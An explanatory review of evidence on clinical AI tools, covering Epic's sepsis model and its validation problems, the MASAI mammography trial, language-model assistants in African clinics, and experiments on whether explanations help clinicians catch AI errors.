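Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

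Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alarms were true, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. Just 183 alarms were for patients whom doctors had not treated in time, the ones an alarm could have helped most.

The two sets of results differed largely because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician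 had acted. Testing on held-out data could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients were labeled the same way. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins.

Later work suggested the same. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers thought some of the model's inputs might encode clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. The model did not seem to extract more from the patient data than the clinicians did.

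Reading the model might have revealed this sooner. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a form of logistic regression and lists its use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for its poor performance. Such a formula may be a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked how the warning would help someone who had already prescribed them. But she couldn't have worked out from the formula that the model would miss two-thirds of the cases at Michigan.

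In 2022 Epic released version 2, which combines many decision trees and would be hard to follow even if Epic published it. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the systems, they set each cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate among those tested | AUC | Cut-off (0–100) | Alarms that were true |
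|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, and version 2, the less readable model, was more accurate at all four systems. But Epic had also corrected problems in the data and added local tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the trees. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so the 0.63 from 2021 described its accuracy at one hospital in one period, not a fixed property of the model.

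The table leaves out some of the patients who most needed a warning. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

### Why most alarms are false

Even at MetroHealth, with an AUC of 0.92, four alarms in five were false. The main reason is that few patients get sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 while it ran silently at three hospitals around Boston. Its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, which gives roughly these numbers:

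| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 650 | 3,832 |
| No alarm | 399 | 27,070 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 |

The model raised an alarm for most patients with sepsis and for only one in eight of the others. But there were 29 times as many others, so 3,832 of the 4,482 alarms were false. The share of alarms that are true is the *positive predictive value*:

(sensitivity × disease rate) / (sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate))

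With the same sensitivity and specificity, this share falls steeply as the disease becomes rarer:

| Patients with the disease | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 30% | 68% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 3.3% (the Boston hospitals) | 14.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

For half of the alarms in Boston to be true, the model would have to flag about 2% of patients without sepsis instead of 12%. How staff respond determines whether six false alarms for each true one are too many. A nurse can recheck seven patients with fairly little effort, but giving all seven strong antibiotics would be a bad idea.

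The number of false alarms and the AUC also depend on how researchers count alarms, so a hospital that asks only for "the AUC" could receive any of several figures. The figures above use only the highest score from each stay. Tuttle and colleagues also went through the stays hour by hour, checking whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know when an alarm goes off. By that method, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. When they simulated the common practice of muting alarms for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

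### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens. About 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, should develop the condition. Researchers check this by grouping patients by predicted risk and comparing the prediction for each group with the share who developed the condition. AUC can't reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor weighing the risk of sepsis against the side effects of antibiotics would be using the wrong number. Version 1 of the Epic model ranked patients poorly at Michigan and was also poorly calibrated there.

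A model calibrated at one hospital can overestimate risk at another simply because the disease is less common there. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 6.4% of patients get sepsis, as in Oregon, and gives one patient a 20% risk, or odds of 1 to 4. At a hospital with a rate of 1.8%, like MetroHealth, the odds of sepsis before considering a patient's findings are only about 27% as high. If sepsis looks the same in both places, a patient with identical findings there has a risk of about 6%. The hospital can correct this by checking the predictions against its own patients' outcomes and rescaling them to fit.

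Version 2 outputs a score from 0 to 100 rather than a probability, and the cut-off that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many of the cases it caught with its own.

### The MASAI trial

None of these studies could show whether patients did better because of the model. The strongest evidence of that kind for a medical black box comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

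In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also flagged suspicious findings in the image, but it gave radiologists no explanation of how the network had arrived at the score or the flags. About nine in ten mammograms had a single reader, for an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, and the measured workload fell by 44%.

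The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some are tumours that the radiologists overlooked. The last row below comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises the trial's earlier results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
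|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The design suits the question because a method that nearly halves the reading work is worth having even if women do no better with it. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38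 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from additional cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained earlier treatment, or they might never have caused any harm. The position paper notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. Following the women through later screening rounds would give better evidence of whether they benefited.

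The trial compared two complete ways of working, so we can't attribute its results to any one part of the AI-supported method. The flags may have more than made up for the loss of a second reader, or the score may have made radiologists look harder at the riskiest images. Researchers would need a third group of women, whose radiologists saw the scores but no flags, to measure what the flags contributed. MASAI also didn't test whether an explanation would have helped, which only experiments that vary the explanation can do. It does show that a screening programme can get good results from a network whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as radiologists read every image.

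Larger studies without randomisation support the Swedish result. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark's national programme, detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Something other than the AI could explain part of either difference, but the Swedish result now looks less likely to be due to chance.

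### How common such evidence is

Few medical AI systems have evidence like this. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, includes 54 randomised trials published between 2017 and 2025. They evaluated 54 different systems, so hardly any system can have had a second trial to confirm the first. The trials also differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

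The number of trials depends on which ones a review admits. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 trials in that field alone. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but that measure was mostly something like the time needed to read a scan. Only seven had a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds followed patients for less than a year. Together, the trials of AI support for reading heart images found 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks, though Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence across all outcomes as low or very low. The largest trial, which supplied more than 90% of the review's patients, gave UK clinicians AI stethoscopes and found no significant rise in diagnoses of heart failure.

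*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of hospital medicine, also concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they benefit patients.

### Language-model assistants

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built an assistant called AI Consult that uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every surveyed clinician who had used it said it improved their care. But the error rates came from reviews of the records, which omit anything a clinician failed to notice or write down.

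Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the assistant and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. An expert panel that didn't know which group each patient was in judged whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms or the clinician had missed a diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

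The notes did get better, in that experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. The experts also rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 of the assistant's most urgent warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians fully followed only 20% of them, and the experts thought the decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28% of cases. The disappointing result may therefore be partly due to how people used the advice, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

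*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on the same patients in Nigeria. Community health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

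Laboratory tests supported the physicians. After the model's comments, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This result is a reason for caution about judging a medical assistant by how good its written output looks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found better documentation alongside factual error rates of around 26% to 36% in their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*.

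### Other patients and other versions

A test result applies to the patients and the software in the test. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

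This isn't true of every model. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's hospitals, in another health system's emergency departments, where it reached AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites. A hospital can't know in advance whether the model it has bought will perform as well on its own patients.

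Software updates raise the same question even when the patients don't change. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The new version would send more of these cancers to two readers, so it is probably at least as good, but the trial didn't test it. Among cancers that screening had missed, the share with the top score was about 45% with both versions.

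That last figure also shows why tests on old images can't replace trials. In MASAI the rate of interval cancers fell by 12%, which may have been chance, whereas the figure could be taken to mean that the software would prevent almost half of them. A high score only helps if a radiologist then sees something suspicious enough to recall the woman.

Language models change faster than screening software. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment. Repeating the trial for every new version would be impractical, since each version would be out of date before its trial finished. A hospital that updates its model has to rely partly on cheaper tests and on the assumption that the new version is no worse in ways those tests don't measure.

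### Small groups and rare failures

Even a large study may include too few people from a small group to tell whether a model works badly for them. At the Boston hospitals, version 2 caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% among patients under 34. That group had just 54 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. Tuttle and colleagues judged performance similar across racial groups, but with only 77 cases among Black patients, the estimate for them is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Narrower groups, such as young Black women with kidney disease, would have very few sepsis cases even in a study of nearly 32,000 hospital stays.

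For rare failures, a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

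p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. MASAI's AI group had about 53,000 women. If a fault never appeared among them, such as the software giving the lowest score to an obvious tumour next to an unusual implant, the upper limit on its rate would be 3/53,000, or about 1 in 17,700. The trial therefore could not rule out a fault that affects one woman in 20,000, which would have a 7% chance of causing no failures in a group that size. Ruling it out would take 60,000 cases without a failure. In a programme that screens a million women, such a fault would occur about 50 times.

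In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to the assistant among the 4,693 patients in the AI group's main analysis. That is reassuring, but the upper limit on the rate of such harm is still about 1 in 1,560 patients, and this assumes that the reviewers recognised every harm the assistant caused. When a bad outcome also occurs in ordinary care, researchers have to compare its rate in two groups, which takes far more patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

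The limit can be much worse if failures cluster. If a fault affects every image from one type of scanner, a trial of 53,000 women that used three types of scanner has in effect tested only three cases.

With a very small readable model, people can check rare combinations of inputs without waiting for them to occur. The seizure score has six yes-or-no items, so a doctor could go through all 64 possible combinations in an afternoon, whereas nobody could check every possible input to a mammogram network. The doctor would still not know whether the predicted risk was right for an unusual patient, but she would have seen any strange output the score could give.

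### Monitoring and local validation

Defenders of testing can reply that it should continue after a trial. London's conditions include continued audits, and hospitals can test a model on their own patients before using it. These checks answer much of the worry about changed populations. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study tuned version 2 locally, and the study provides the figures they need to choose a cut-off. Monitoring can also provide the large samples that trials lack. MetroHealth alone had 103,818 eligible visits in a little over a year, so it could pass 60,000 cases in about seven months.

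However, monitoring finds a rare failure only after it has affected a patient, and only if someone notices. A model in use also affects the records that people later use to judge it. If a nurse responds to an alarm and early treatment prevents sepsis, the alarm looks false. A false alarm can also look correct, because the usual definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change after it was introduced. Running a model silently avoids the problem, but they couldn't run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alarms.

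The larger weakness is that many hospitals don't do these checks. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any internal validation. Trial reports also often omit details that would help a hospital decide what to watch for. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review from October 2026, found that only 36.5% of trials fully reported an analysis of the system's errors, and none described how they handled poor-quality input data.

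Hospitals are also slow to act on bad results. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a meta-analysis of 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate locally. But by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

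## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Testing never finds all of a model's errors, so hospitals count on clinicians to notice the rest. Many people hope explanations will help clinicians do this. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

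Researchers can run a fairly simple experiment to test whether explanations help clinicians tell right AI predictions from wrong ones. They give clinicians the same cases and AI predictions, some of them wrong, and show the explanations to a random half of the clinicians. Then they compare how often each group rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

Many studies leave out part of this design. If the comparison group has no AI, the result mixes the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the prediction. If the AI is always right, anything that makes clinicians agree with it will raise their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. Even an empty explanation might do well in such a test. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by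 Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

### A biased model with a heat map

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73.0% of the time on the two cases they assessed without AI.

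Each clinician then saw six cases with AI predictions. Three came from a sound model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points from the 73.0% baseline:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
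|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps made no significant difference to clinicians' accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

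When the biased model relied on age, the heat maps gave fairly obvious clues by highlighting signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. They missed a problem that the maps correctly showed, whereas critics usually object that heat maps misrepresent the model or show too little of what it does. However, clinicians had to work out for themselves that a bright patch over the bones meant the model was responding to age. A plain statement that the model had added risk because the patient was over 80 might have worked better, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test one.

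### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review also reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Dratsch's team had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

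| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those cases wrong. These results may not apply in a real clinic, where radiologists would have more time to notice that a product was wrong so often.

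Other work also finds that inexperienced people are more easily misled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues (not the team whose language model wrote medical rules). Explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians better resisted incorrect advice. Beginners may also gain the most from good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a system with explanations made junior clinicians' insulin doses more accurate but hardly changed those of senior clinicians. Both groups became more confident, so the senior clinicians' extra confidence had little to do with better decisions.

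Automation bias also grows as the output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An explanation should therefore help most when it makes checking easier. If an explanation lists "potassium 6.1", a doctor can look up the laboratory result in seconds. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the faint shadow there is a tumour, which is the difficult part.

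*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* concludes that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. When an explanation makes clinicians agree more often with an AI that is usually right, their average accuracy will rise, but they will also accept more of the errors they were supposed to catch.

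### Lung lesions and circuit boards

The best evidence in favour of heat maps may show this effect. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. All the radiologists saw the AI's score for each image, and a random half of them also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of images with lesions and the share of images without lesions that a radiologist judged correctly.

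| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, but radiologists who saw them overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 50 images. With the maps, the average radiologist accepted about four more of the 45 correct predictions and overruled about 0.3 fewer of the five wrong ones. The gain outweighs the loss, which may be due to chance because each radiologist saw so few errors. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the benefit came from fewer false alarms.

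Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They quote Senoner and colleagues, who write in their discussion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This was true of the factory workers in a companion experiment, but not of the radiologists.

The 48 factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards for Siemens. With heat maps, their balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% without the maps. They also had a picture of a faultless board next to each image, so when a map highlighted a component, they could compare it with the same component on the faultless board and see at once whether anything was missing. This probably explains much of the difference from the radiologists' results, since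 radiologists have no picture of the same patient's chest guaranteed to be free of lesions.

Geneticists did no better than radiologists at rejecting incorrect AI advice. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 geneticists diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI predictions. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw saliency maps. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. Confidence in these cases fell by 0.15 on a five-point scale with the maps and by 0.06 without them, so the maps may have raised some doubts, but they didn't make the diagnoses more accurate.

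### Fifty-one imaging studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They counted the results of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
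| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safety studies bear most directly on whether clinicians catch errors. In one of the two with negative results, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had included because the AI got them wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. Their accuracy was highest with the simplest version of the AI and fell as the researchers added detail.

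The positive results for accuracy also look better than they are, because the review includes studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. The review lists this as a benefit, but the maps added only 0.8 of the six percentage points, which wasn't a significant gain. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31% changed for the worse.

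Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and eight at low risk, automatically rating any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. None of the studies measured whether patients did better.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a tracking study in which physicians did not spend more time looking at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. The review's summaries of opinion also need some care, because it reports high satisfaction in what appears to be the geneticists' study, whereas Sümer and colleagues report that the participants were sceptical of the explanations.

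Only four studies tested AI with real or nearly real patients in the clinic. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, found a significant improvement. An explanation may therefore fail because doctors ignore the AI, not only because they trust it too much.

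A broader review also found mixed results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, identified 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies reported both benefits and drawbacks.

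### Do readable models do better?

Most of this evidence concerns explanations added to black boxes, which Rudin would reject anyway. Of the 51 imaging studies, 37 used methods that highlight or score parts of the input, while only six used concept-based explanations and four used models that were readable by design. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) also describes the evidence on concept-based explanations as very limited. Developers generally assume that users will notice and correct a wrongly scored concept, but few have tested this.

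The evidence is limited and mixed. In three small studies of prostate scans, radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly, but seven radiologists who used an interactive concept-based system understood it, trusted it and scored the scans more accurately. In another study, concept scores and comparisons with prototypes made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions whether the predictions were right or wrong, a problem heat maps also have.

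In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) report a large benefit from a prototype model. The team, which included Rudin, built a network that recognises several of the EEG patterns that earn points in the seizure score. It shows the user a similar recording from an earlier patient, along with the probability of each pattern. Eight people who weren't EEG experts, including a nurse and an EEG technician, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it. They also took longer over each recording with the model, 32 seconds instead of 25, so they probably weren't just copying its answer.

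But the users had either the whole system or no AI, so we can't tell how much the earlier recordings helped. A black box that showed only the probabilities might have helped almost as much. The experiment also doesn't show how often users caught the model's mistakes. Barnett and colleagues found that their model classified the patterns more accurately than the black-box network that supplied its starting weights, which supports Rudin's view that interpretable models needn't be less accurate.

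*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a readable model more carefully, though with apartment prices instead of patients. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see the formula. The formula was the model itself, so it was a perfectly faithful explanation. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment and another used eight.

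People who saw the two-fact formula were better than the others at predicting the model's output. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. The model also priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

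Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: people were too busy with the formula to notice the strange apartment. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for those participants the difference between the readable model and the black box almost disappeared. Overload would also explain why people did particularly badly with the eight-fact formula in the first two experiments.

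This result weakens one defence of explanations. Hatherley and colleagues value them partly because they help users predict what a model will do. The people who saw the two-fact formula gained this ability, but it didn't help them catch the model's worst mistake.

The finding is consistent with the case of the asthma rule, in which pneumonia researchers found a dangerous error by reading their model. They read it before anyone used it and had time to ask where each pattern came from. A doctor with a patient waiting is more like the participants in the price experiments, who had to divide their attention between making an estimate and reading a formula. Readable models may therefore prevent more errors when developers and hospitals inspect them in advance than when clinicians see them beside each prediction. Doctors might notice an unusual patient more readily than laypeople notice an unusual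 apartment, though, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a medical score.

### Making clinicians think first

Designers can discourage people from accepting advice too easily by making it harder to accept without thinking. Both positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review came from such designs. A "frictional" system showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with the clearest benefit for specialists. A "judicial" system gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, this improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the AI's reliability.

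Ud Din and colleagues think these designs work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the two studies had only 26 clinicians between them. In the strongest study in favour of example-based explanations, the 118 participants preferred images altered to change the AI's answer over two kinds of highlighting. They weren't medical experts, so the study can't show that such images help doctors.

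Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried this in their third experiment, and participants with the readable model corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. The geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study also made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, but many of them abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Deciding first may help people notice an unusual case, but evidently it doesn't always give them the confidence to keep their own answer.

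A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed the disease more often, possibly because they took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every incorrect prediction, along with some correct ones. A real system would have to estimate which predictions are wrong, so clinicians would still see some incorrect ones.

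### Conversational AI

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language could worsen automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, likewise points out that earlier work mostly measured whether the model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations affected physicians' decisions.

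*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for a conversational system to present its reasons: decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. Twenty-two general practitioners each used the system to diagnose 40 patients with lung disease. The format affected how long they took, how much effort they reported and how much they trusted the system. They trusted it most with highlighted text and reported the least effort with decision trees, but no format made them significantly more accurate.

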